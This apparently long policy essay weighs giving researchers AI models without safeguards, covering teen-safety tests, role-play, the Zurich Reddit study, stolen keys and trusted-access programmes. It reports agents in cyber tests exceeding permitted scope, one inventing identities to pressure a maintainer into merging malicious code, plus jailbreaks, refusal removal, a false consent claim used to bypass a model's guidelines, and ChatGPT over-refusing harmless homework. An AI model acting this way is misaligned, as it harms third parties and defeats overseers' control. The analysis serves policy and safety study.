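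Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested seven kinds of risk and got no alerts for hate speech, fraud, malware or invasions of privacy. The alerts were probably working as intended, since OpenAI had only said that they covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, according to Common Sense Media. The study did find that ChatGPT often refused harmless homework questions, including historical analysis that quoted slurs, without notifying parents, a fault that a crisis test would miss.

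Common Sense Media also measured whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to sources of help. Three psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 prompts in advance as calling for a crisis resource, so the testers could not adjust the standard after seeing an answer. The testers ran these 201 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teenage mode in August 2026. The share of answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two runs, so the new mode may not have caused these changes.

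The Common Sense Media institute that did this work takes money from industry, including makers of products it reviews, according to the organization's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute says it keeps full editorial control. Publishing the prompts and answers would let other researchers check its judgements.

### Meta's fake accounts and the rules against them

The largest known test of this type was commercial. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises an investigation by WIRED. Hundreds of contractors working on a Meta project created fake under-18 accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI and recorded the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders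 and at least 239 about sex or romance.

Meta called the work responsible and standard in the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, disagreed, saying that safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Meta says it does not train its own models on such comparisons. Its own product has done badly in similar tests. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, which also used accounts with teenage ages, describes the product's self-harm detection as "fundamentally broken".

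None of the three rivals had agreed to the tests, and The Next Web reports that all three bar such testing in their terms. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards. The same terms apply to an academic who opens a false teenage account. Some material involving minors is illegal to create even in a test, although two lawyers who saw examples of Meta's prompts thought they did not contain such material.

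Researchers posing as users therefore need permission to use a false identity, not a model with fewer safeguards. The company must still treat their accounts like any other. During the October test, OpenAI warned the Irish parent that it would temporarily pause the teenager's account, and then did so before the researchers had finished. The pause would have been a good safeguard for a real teenager. If OpenAI had marked the account as a test and exempted it from pauses, the researchers would never have discovered this safeguard. A company can promise not to punish researchers afterwards without marking their accounts in its automatic systems.

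### What changes in a long conversation

After the first round of the October test, the researchers continued each of the 71 conversations that had ended in a safe answer for up to 20 more minutes. They often said the question was for homework, research or a story. They got harmful answers in another 49 cases, which raised the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. The figure might have been higher if they had not counted attempts cut short by the Irish pause as safe.

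It is tempting to conclude that ChatGPT's safeguards wear down as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI has admitted that they do become less reliable, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. But the rise from 41% to 82% is weak evidence for it, because the researchers also changed their story and had more than one try. Suppose that every attempt had the same 41% chance of producing a harmful answer, however long the conversation had lasted. The chance of at least one harmful answer in three attempts would then be

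1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79%

Repetition alone could therefore account for most of the increase, though it probably accounts for less, because the 71 questions that got safe answers at first are likely to be ones ChatGPT handles better. The cause hardly matters to a parent, since a persistent teenager gets the harmful answer either way, but a developer needs to know it because a safeguard that weakens over time needs a different fix from one that fails at random.

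Researchers could separate the causes by asking the same question as the first message, after 50 messages of harmless conversation, and after 50 messages in which the supposed user becomes steadily more distressed. They would need to repeat each version many times. If the answers get worse after harmless conversation, length is the problem. If they get worse only after the distressed conversation, the model is probably reacting to what the user has said.

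Some product features appear only in long conversations. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the August launch, Common Sense Media saw two of the reminders meant to encourage teenagers to take a break, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts over three hours in separate chats saw none. The reminders apparently depend on the length of one chat, not on how long the teenager has been using the app. A test that starts a new chat for each question would miss the reminders.

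Long tests also revealed problems that have little to do with the model's training. During an escalating conversation about hearing voices and not sleeping, ChatGPT displayed a request to compare two versions of an answer. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. Testers using a helpful-only model through an API would not have seen either request.

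A refusal can also have effects that a single-question test does not record. Tang and colleagues asked 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate refusals in realistic scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 3.49 for the immediate effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect. The sample was small and opinions varied widely, so the gap between the averages is uncertain. Interviews with 16 people suggested that the effect depends on what the user expected beforehand and what support they found afterwards, which a test that only scores every refusal as a success would not measure.

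### When the model plays the dangerous person

Ordinary models will readily take on some unpleasant views. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) asked four open-weight models to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with 126 statements from psychological questionnaires about conspiracy thinking. Three of the models were ordinary, including Google's Gemma 3, and the fourth was a version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed.

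When given no role, the models leaned towards agreeing that important truths are hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and towards rejecting claims about UFOs (2.2). The altered Gemma agreed more strongly with conspiracy statements. The researchers then had the models predict the answers of 160 people with particular ages, incomes, political views and other characteristics. These personas moved the answers towards the neutral score of 3, so agreement rose where the models had been sceptical, but only to roughly neutral.

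The effect was much larger when the instructions also listed some conspiracy beliefs that the person held. Average agreement then rose above 4.5 on every conspiracy theme, without triggering the models' safeguards. The average includes the altered Gemma, but that model can't be responsible for the result. Even if it had given the maximum score of 5 every time, the other three would have had to average more than 4.3:

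(4 × 4.5 − 5) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3

Corso and colleagues do not consider it a safety failure when a model plays an assigned role, because models are meant to follow such instructions. They are more concerned that models have strong safeguards against overt racism but much weaker ones against a conspiratorial outlook. Refusals are therefore not much of an obstacle for someone who wants to simulate a conspiracy believer.

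The simulated believers were still not very realistic. In real people, conspiracy thinking tends to go with less open-minded thinking, but the models' scores for open-mindedness rose slightly when they received conspiracy beliefs. The models also associated conspiracy beliefs with older people, whereas earlier research found them more common among the young or found no effect of age. An average above 4.5 on a five-point scale leaves little room for the doubts and inconsistencies that real believers have. Refusals caused none of these errors, so removing refusals would probably not fix them.

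Staying in character is also much harder than ticking a number on a questionnaire. A simulated patient might accept help the first time a trainee offers it, or a simulated abuser might suddenly admit fault. The trainee would notice a refusal, but a softened portrayal could teach them that a weak response works.

Two of ChatGPT's answers in Common Sense Media's role-play tests might be too tame for a trainer to use. When testers asked it to act out a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, it declined to play her and then narrated the scene as a calm bystander. In a scene about a shooting at a carnival, it played a father who thought about finding cover and waiting for the emergency services, similar to the advice in a safety leaflet. Common Sense Media counts both answers as failures because OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid violent role-play in the first person, even when it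 is not graphic. That rule does not apply to adult accounts, so ChatGPT may play these scenes more frankly there.

Safeguards probably interfere with some roles more than others. A model playing a patient in crisis has to express despair but does not have to give dangerous instructions. A model playing an extremist recruiter has to argue for violence. In FAR.AI's retest, two of the three leading models almost never did so, but the third nearly always did, so a researcher might only need to change models.

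Selvaganapathy and Nasim's work with political personas gives some reason to think that safety training can make a model harder to steer, but their models were classifying posts, not acting a part. For a more direct test, researchers could have the altered and ordinary versions of Gemma play the same patients and abusers, mix the transcripts with sessions played by human actors, and ask experienced clinicians to rate their realism without knowing which was which. If the altered Gemma did better than the ordinary one, researchers would have a case for asking developers for a helpful-only version of a stronger model. If both did much worse than the actors, the models would need more skill or better instructions, which removing the safeguards would not provide.

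### Scripts, clinicians and simulated users

Researchers can do much of this work without a developer's help. A fixed script is the simplest tool for studying how a chatbot treats vulnerable users, because testers can send identical messages to two products or two versions of one product and compare the answers. But after an unexpected answer, the next line of the script may make no sense. The four teenagers in Common Sense Media's alert test had instructions on how to escalate, which left the testers free to respond to the chatbot's answers. This made the conversations more natural but harder to repeat exactly.

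Clinicians can make both methods more realistic. They can write composite cases based on their experience, check that a supposed patient's messages are plausible, and decide beforehand what a good answer would contain. For training, they can write the hardest things a simulated patient says and leave an ordinary model to fill in the rest of the conversation. A refusal then matters less, because the clinicians have already written the important lines.

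A second model can also play the user, as one did in FAR.AI's persuasion tests. This is inexpensive and works for conversations of any length. But the second model may have its own safeguards, and if they make a simulated teenager accept help too quickly, the chatbot being tested will look better than it is. An open-weight model is a sensible choice because researchers can adjust it. Researchers also need to check its messages against the way real people write. Ersoz and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to draft the children's questions for their study, and they warn that real children misspell words, repeat themselves and drift off the subject. Companies could provide summary statistics from real conversations for this check without sharing the chats themselves.

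Automated conversations usually run through a programming interface, while teenagers use the app. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app was safer than the interface. However, the app mostly used a different model from the one tested through the interface, so the audit could not show whether the model or the app's extra protections made the difference. To address this, Ersoz and colleagues developed their questions through the interface and then had people enter them by hand in a child's account. This is slow, but it is the only one of these methods that also tests the parental alerts.

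## The risks of giving researchers models without safeguards

A lab may want a helpful-only model to simulate a more convincing abuser or to generate propaganda that GPT-5.2 would not write. The developer also has to consider people outside the lab, because the same model may help someone break into a computer system, and the lab could lose control of its account, its files or its experiment. How much harm follows depends largely on what the people who obtain the model could have done without it.

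### Approved users and stolen keys

Vetting may let through someone who means harm. Charnock and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. An approved account is poorly suited to most crimes, however, because the developer knows whose it is and can log every request. Someone who only wants racist posts can download a model and use it without being logged. The risk comes mainly from people who want something that no downloadable model offers.

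A person with legitimate access can also let others in. In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was. Its members had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had got beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. This outcome was partly luck, because the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

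Thieves can get access to a model without an insider's help by stealing a key, the code that identifies a customer to an AI company's servers. In March 2026 attackers stole one from METR, an organisation that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. The key worked only for public models, and METR (2026) believes that the attackers saw no sensitive information. But *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they used about $600,000 of credit and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR was not paying for the credit, which may be one reason nobody noticed sooner. If the key had been for a helpful-only model, the thieves could have used it for weeks without refusals.

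METR called the theft a near-miss and has spent more on security since. Many university labs would find that hard to afford, and an access scheme might include dozens of them. Suppose each of 100 labs had a 1% chance of losing a key in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer therefore has to plan for stolen keys, but it can limit the damage by capping each lab's usage. The Potsdam group sent each model 1,836 requests, which would cost a tiny fraction of $600,000.

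### Leaked text and leaked models

If a model without safeguards leaks, its users can write new hateful posts about any target they choose, and nobody can recall the copies. This differs from a leak of a lab's collection of hateful posts, which only lets people repost what the collection already contains.

GPT-4chan, the model whose bots posted 15,000 messages in a day, spread this way in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had retrained an open model called GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board. He released the model, a website where anyone could talk to it, and a video about the bots. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and soon removed it. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

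Kilcher had warned users that "the model is quite vile", according to Fortune (2022), and defended the project for starting a discussion about how people interact with bots. But hundreds of researchers signed a statement, led by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University, that said "his actions deserve censure", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

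The Gradient accepts that the model could have been useful for research, for example by producing extra text to train hate speech detectors. But Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for a copy, as he did for his records of the bots' conversations. Several earlier teams had trained models to write hate speech and published their work without releasing the models. In Kilcher's defence, he had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, but its feature for restricting access was not ready. One of its staff later said the company should probably have asked him to wait.

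### Experiments on people who have not agreed

Researchers can also do harm with a model that never leaves their control, by using it on people who don't know they are in a study. The volunteers in the conspiracy experiments knew they were talking to an AI and received a correction afterwards. When a team linked to the University of Zurich experimented on users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, the users didn't know they were talking to an AI and received no correction.

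People on this forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The team's accounts replied to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to its summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between 9% and 18% of the AI replies earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with about 3% of human replies. For one group of posts, a model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier writing. The accounts also claimed false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

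The team used models with safeguards: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1. Munger points out in *do not worry about ethical implications* that the team's instructions to one model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. He sees this as a deliberate way to get around the model's ethical guidelines. With a model without safeguards, the team would not have needed the false statement.

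Ethical review did not prevent the harm either. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university's ethics committee called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow Reddit's rules fully. The researchers did not tell participants until the experiment was over, and they broke the forum's ban on AI comments. The lead researcher had left the university before the experiment began, so the university said it was not responsible. A developer that relies on a university to supervise an account needs to know when the account holder leaves.

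The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit suspended the accounts and its top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the university said the results would not be published. The researchers first defended the study as too important to abandon, then apologised. The ethics committee now plans to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments on them.

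The best defence of the study is that paid volunteers know researchers are watching, so laboratory results may not hold on a real forum. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers may sometimes proceed without participants' consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she says the risk must be low, no other method can be available, and there must be enough to learn. Researchers must also promptly explain the study to participants and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, and thinks that posing as a therapist probably meant the study was not low-risk. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first.

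It is also unclear how much the experiment taught anyone. The team discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because somebody had deleted them, and Munger argues that this could explain the whole effect. That goes too far. If deletions were equally common in every group, and none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the rate for personalised replies would still be

18% × 478 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 8%

That is well above the 3% for human replies. But the team did not separate the effect of the model's skill from the effects of its reply length and invented life stories, so the result gives little evidence of why the AI was more persuasive.

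### The people who read the material

The specialists who labelled the *HateBench* answers did more than 22,000 readings in total, about a third of which were of hateful text. Reading disturbing material for a living can cause lasting distress. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American content moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. The case shows that the danger is real, but not how large it is for a research team, because the moderators also dealt with images and videos and did the work for much longer than most academic studies last.

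A model without safeguards does not necessarily make this worse, since a team that collects posts written by people has to read them too. Software can also do much of the reading. Becker and colleagues left most of their labelling to an AI judge, though this made the labels less accurate. Role-play is harder to hand over to software. Someone who spends an hour talking to a simulated abuser is the target of the abuse, and may find that more upsetting than reading insults about other people. Researchers can at least agree to this beforehand and stop when they want, provided that students and hired assistants feel free to refuse.

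Some of the harm comes from the public. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a safety researcher who criticised GPT-4chan, received a wave of transphobic messages, which Kilcher condemned. The Zurich team has stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals.

### Publication that helps abusers

Published research can help people outside the research project remove safeguards. Some researchers investigated what happens inside a model when it refuses a request, and others used their findings to develop a cheap way of removing refusals from open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this history and identifies 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, some of them made with that method.

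They plan to release their list of models and a catalogue of the applications that run on them, which poses a similar problem. Hugging Face usually acts only when users report a model, so the list could help it find models to remove. But anyone looking for an uncensored model could also use the list to find one.

The usual argument for publishing is that companies fix the flaws they hear about, as OpenAI apparently did after *HateBench*. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers can warn the developer first and leave the exact wording of an attack out of their paper, but then others can't check the result unless they have another way to get that wording.

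### Agents with internet access

Vetting and careful publication don't address unintended harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents as models connected to tools and designed to act on their own over many steps. A model that only writes text depends on a person or another program to use what it writes. An agent with internet access can open accounts, send messages and run code before anyone reads its output.

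On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had exceeded the permitted limits in security tests by two outside organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests cybersecurity. Both had asked models to break into simulated computer systems and find hidden information.

| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On, so that the agents could download tools | Meant to be off, but a misconfiguration left it on |
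| What went wrong | 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol | A model broke into a real website |
| Containment | AISI stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of detection | Irregular paused the tests and began repairs |
| Known harm on disclosure | None | None beyond the website's own data, with an audit still under way |

AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the other 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it invented several identities and used them to press the person in charge to accept the code, but that person refused.

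AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do, and had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. The task was difficult, and mistakes in some of the instructions led an agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also had no system for watching the tests as they ran. The actions began on 25 July, and its general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Containment then took an hour.

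In an exercise at Irregular, the invented target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model had been told it had no internet access, and it apparently mistook the real site for part of the exercise. It broke into the site through a basic security weakness.

Anthropic had similar trouble with tests built by one of its evaluation partners. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. A fourth break-in, from January 2026, came to light only in August because the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

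These cases don't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later ones found and used. It is also unclear how much difference the classifiers would have made. They might have blocked some of the actions, but they might also have blocked the permitted exercise.

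The incidents are nevertheless a good reason to treat agents separately from models that only produce text. A government institute with a security team had trouble controlling its agents, and a university lab would probably do worse. Most of the hate speech, persuasion and role-play studies described earlier need only a model that returns text to the researchers or to volunteers who have agreed to talk to it. The main exception is research on automated propaganda, in which an agent might manage accounts and decide what to post. Researchers can run such an agent on a simulated social network.

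### What access adds to what anyone can download

A stolen key or a leaked model matters more when people can't get the same help elsewhere. Researchers call the extra harm marginal risk. As a rough formula:

marginal risk = chance that an abuser gets access × (harm they could do with it − harm they could do anyway)

If the two amounts of harm are equal, the marginal risk is zero, however careless the lab is with its key.

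Kilcher made an early version of this argument in 2022, when he asked his critics to name a likely harm from GPT-4chan that people could not already cause with an older model such as GPT-2. The Gradient replied that a model already trained on abuse saves people the work of training their own. That was a good answer in 2022, but now that there are thousands of uncensored models, one more saves hardly anyone any work. A weakness of the argument is that these releases together have made abuse much easier, even though each new one adds little. A research model that stays on the developer's servers does not add to the supply of uncensored models unless its weights leak.

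Giving researchers a model without safeguards adds almost no risk of crude hateful text, because anyone can already download such a model. The most downloaded "uncensored" model that Lin and colleagues mention, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads, and its developer released it without safeguards. A leading model might add more risk for subtle hostility that has to get past a moderator.

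The marginal risk is similarly low for role-play. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play and storytelling. One, Muah.AI, reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Someone who stole a lab's model that plays an extremist or abuser might get more convincing role-play than these services offer, but not a new kind of product. However, some of the material that Lin and colleagues found involves the sexual abuse of children, and a lab that created such material could be breaking the law no matter how much of it already exists.

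Tailored persuasion is the most debatable of the three risks, because leading models may persuade better than the ones people can download. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief more than the older GPT-4o, which was tested on different volunteers. But the newer models had their default safeguards on, so anyone with an account could probably have got the same arguments. A helpful-only version would add most on subjects where the ordinary product refuses, such as calls for violence. On party politics, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to be as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

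The benefit of tailoring is uncertain. In the Zurich experiment, 18% of personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of those written without personal details. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is roughly eight percentage points, so personalisation could make replies much more persuasive or even less persuasive.

A leading model could also hold many more conversations at once than a person, but so could a downloaded model on enough computers. GPT-4chan flooded a forum using 2022 technology. Kilcher argued that most websites require users to log in, and even 4chan eventually blocked him, so getting accounts may be harder than generating text. Limits on use would stop a large campaign but not a small one. The conspiracy experiments had 3,996 volunteers, who typically sent four or five messages each, so a similar study would need 16,000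 to 20,000 replies, slightly more than GPT-4chan's bots posted on their busiest day.

Refusing access can also carry a risk. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards tools that nobody monitors. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. None of this evidence is about academics, but a research lab that is refused access can download an uncensored model the same day, and the developer will not know what the lab does with it.

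### Lifting every safeguard at once

Someone who gets a helpful-only version of a leading model for hate speech research also gets a model that won't refuse to help with hacking or biological weapons. It might provide help in these fields that no downloadable model can match, and that help could do far more harm than another racist post.

The strongest reason to unlock a model by subject is that it limits what thieves gain if they steal a researcher's access key. A lab that studies racist jokes needs only a key that lifts the safeguards on hateful text. Thieves who stole that key would gain something they could have downloaded, but a key that lifts every safeguard may give them help with a cyberattack that they could not have got elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already give auditors only the information their role requires.

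A developer could keep its cyber and biology classifiers on while relaxing the rules on hate speech. It could also supply a helpful-only version of an older model, because a closed model should add less danger as open-weight models catch up with it. An older model would suit many tests of hate speech detectors, but not a study of what the newest models can write.

Unlocking by subject won't separate the risks perfectly. Someone role-playing an extremist recruiter may ask how to build a weapon, and the developer would have to decide which subject the question belongs to. Persuasion is even harder to separate from other risks because it is useful in many crimes. The agent in AISI's tests used invented people and social pressure in a cyberattack, and a criminal could use a model unlocked for persuasion research to write messages that trick people into revealing their passwords. A cyber classifier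 might not recognise such a message, since it can look like ordinary office email. Unlocking hateful text is therefore probably safer than unlocking tailored persuasion, even if the developer leaves every other safeguard on.

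## Trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers

A developer that unlocks a model by subject still has to decide which researchers get access. In a trusted-access programme, applicants must first prove who they are and where they work, and explain what their study is for. If the developer approves, it relaxes certain safeguards for the researcher's account, monitors how the researcher uses it, and later renews or withdraws access.

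Anthropic and OpenAI run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic has another for the life sciences. No company appears to offer one for hate speech, misinformation or dangerous role-play. Researchers in those fields may be able to get free credits, but the ordinary safeguards still apply.

### How the cybersecurity programme works

*Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms Anthropic introduced in October 2026. The programme is for security professionals whose work, such as malware analysis, is interrupted by the company's classifiers. An organisation submits one application with details to confirm its identity, a description of its security work, and a formal statement that it meets certain security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and assigns the organisation to one of three tiers.

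Individuals can join only the lowest tier, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, are for organisations, and the US government helps review new applicants for Specialized Access. Members of every tier are blocked less often but must still follow the whole usage policy. By default, they must also let Anthropic keep records of their use and have people review anything its automatic systems flag. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw access.

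Some of the requirements would have limited the damage from the key stolen from METR, which thieves used for weeks. In the lowest tier, keys now expire after seven days, and members must stop using them from 15 December 2026. A university lab could probably comply, since Anthropic recommends a replacement that does not depend on a long-lived key.

A hate speech lab could complete all these steps and still not get what it needs, because the programme mainly relaxes classifiers. If a company had run a similar programme for hate speech, the Potsdam group would probably have met the same refusals. The group would have needed a different version of the model, such as a helpful-only one.

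An exemption can also come with a grant. In 2026 Anthropic offered credits for research on rare diseases and told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Tying an exemption to a project with a stated purpose would suit most academic studies better than open-ended access.

### What Anthropic offers academics

Academics who study how models misbehave are more likely to apply to the External Researcher Access Program. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, successful applicants usually receive $1,000 of credit for the company's standard models. That is enough for many studies. The Potsdam group sent each model 1,836 short requests, so for one model the credit would allow about 54 cents per request. But the programme is for AI safety and alignment research, so someone who only wants hateful posts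 to test a platform's filter may not qualify.

Members get no exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic acts against an organisation when its rate of violations reaches a threshold, for which the company gives no figure. Half of the Potsdam group's requests asked for hostile text. If Anthropic counted each of those as a violation, an account used only for that study would have a rate of 50%. If colleagues on the same account had also sent 50,000 ordinary requests, the rate would be

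918 ÷ (50,000 + 1,836) ≈ 1.8%

Anthropic recommends that a research programme with many members share one account. Sharing might keep a hate speech study below the threshold, but if Anthropic closed the account, everybody on it would lose access.

Anthropic suggests two alternatives. Under one, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption, and the company labels the account if it agrees. This could help researchers with such a contact in any of the three fields. The exemption protects the account, but the model can still refuse their requests.

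The other alternative is a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks. C# Corner's *Anthropic Launches New Bug Bounty Program* reports that Anthropic's 2025 bounty asked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, against its Constitutional Classifiers. This suits people who study safeguard robustness, but not a misinformation researcher who needs 200 false articles to show to volunteers and has no jailbreak to submit.

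| Anthropic scheme | Who it is for | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | The cost; safeguards and usage policy stay the same |
| Exemption through an employee | Close collaborators of Anthropic staff | Enforcement of the usage policy |
| Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | People looking for jailbreaks | Permission to attack the safeguards in scope |
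| Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | Fewer blocks on cybersecurity work |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Applicants working in the life sciences | Adjusted safeguards for that work |

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* covers only selected government customers. Even an agency permitted to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis may not use it for disinformation campaigns. No published exception covers a study that shows false articles to consenting volunteers, although such a study is not a disinformation campaign.

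Social scientists may also miss out on cheaper access. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) lowers the price without changing the safeguards. It is open to lead researchers at accredited universities and non-profit institutes who work in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. A psychologist who studies persuasion might count as working in a related field, but Anthropic decides this at its sole discretion.

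### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme is also for cybersecurity. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, to refuse worrying cyber requests from everyone except vetted users, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Vetting achieves little if everyone else can get the same help by using a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not run the tests needed to confirm this on the final version.

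Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a similar programme for research into hate speech, misinformation or role-play, and Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published terms for one. Of the 18 help articles in Anthropic's *Safeguards*, two are about the cybersecurity programme and none is about research in these three fields. Anthropic's usage policy leaves room for more programmes, since it lists the two existing ones only as examples.

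Demand probably explains this gap better than risk does. Someone who misused an unlocked model for a cyberattack could do much more damage than someone who used it to write racist posts, which thousands of downloadable models will already produce. But security firms are paying customers, and a classifier that blocks malware analysis interrupts their work every day. Few academics need hateful text from a leading model, and a company may fear that a newspaper will quote that text under its name.

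### What professional evaluators receive

Professional evaluators have had access that academics lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside organisations tested models for cyber and biological risks both with and without safeguards. The company also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, and how much it would help a novice.

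OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). It can therefore supply outsiders with such a version when it thinks the question is important enough. Supplying a helpful-only GPT-5.2 for another conspiracy experiment would probably not require new technology, but OpenAI would have to accept research on persuasion as a reason for access.

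OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, after the company's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators had been asking for similar access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also warned that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them.

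OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The fourth organisation, Transluce, gave its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
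|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | Signals inside models, to monitor and debug training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
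| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Six weeks; no payment to Transluce |

None of the four will study hate speech or false news. Transluce's work on manipulation is closest to the persuasion experiments, but it will examine how well OpenAI tests for manipulation, not how readily volunteers believe what a model tells them.

Critics quickly objected that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the staff's internal Slack messages. Employees can point out what outsiders are missing, so these limits could leave evaluators unaware of questions they ought to ask. Transluce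 itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees whom it has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, described Altman's pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is still worth having, since OpenAI chose credible organisations and nobody forced it to act.

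### Apollo's complaint

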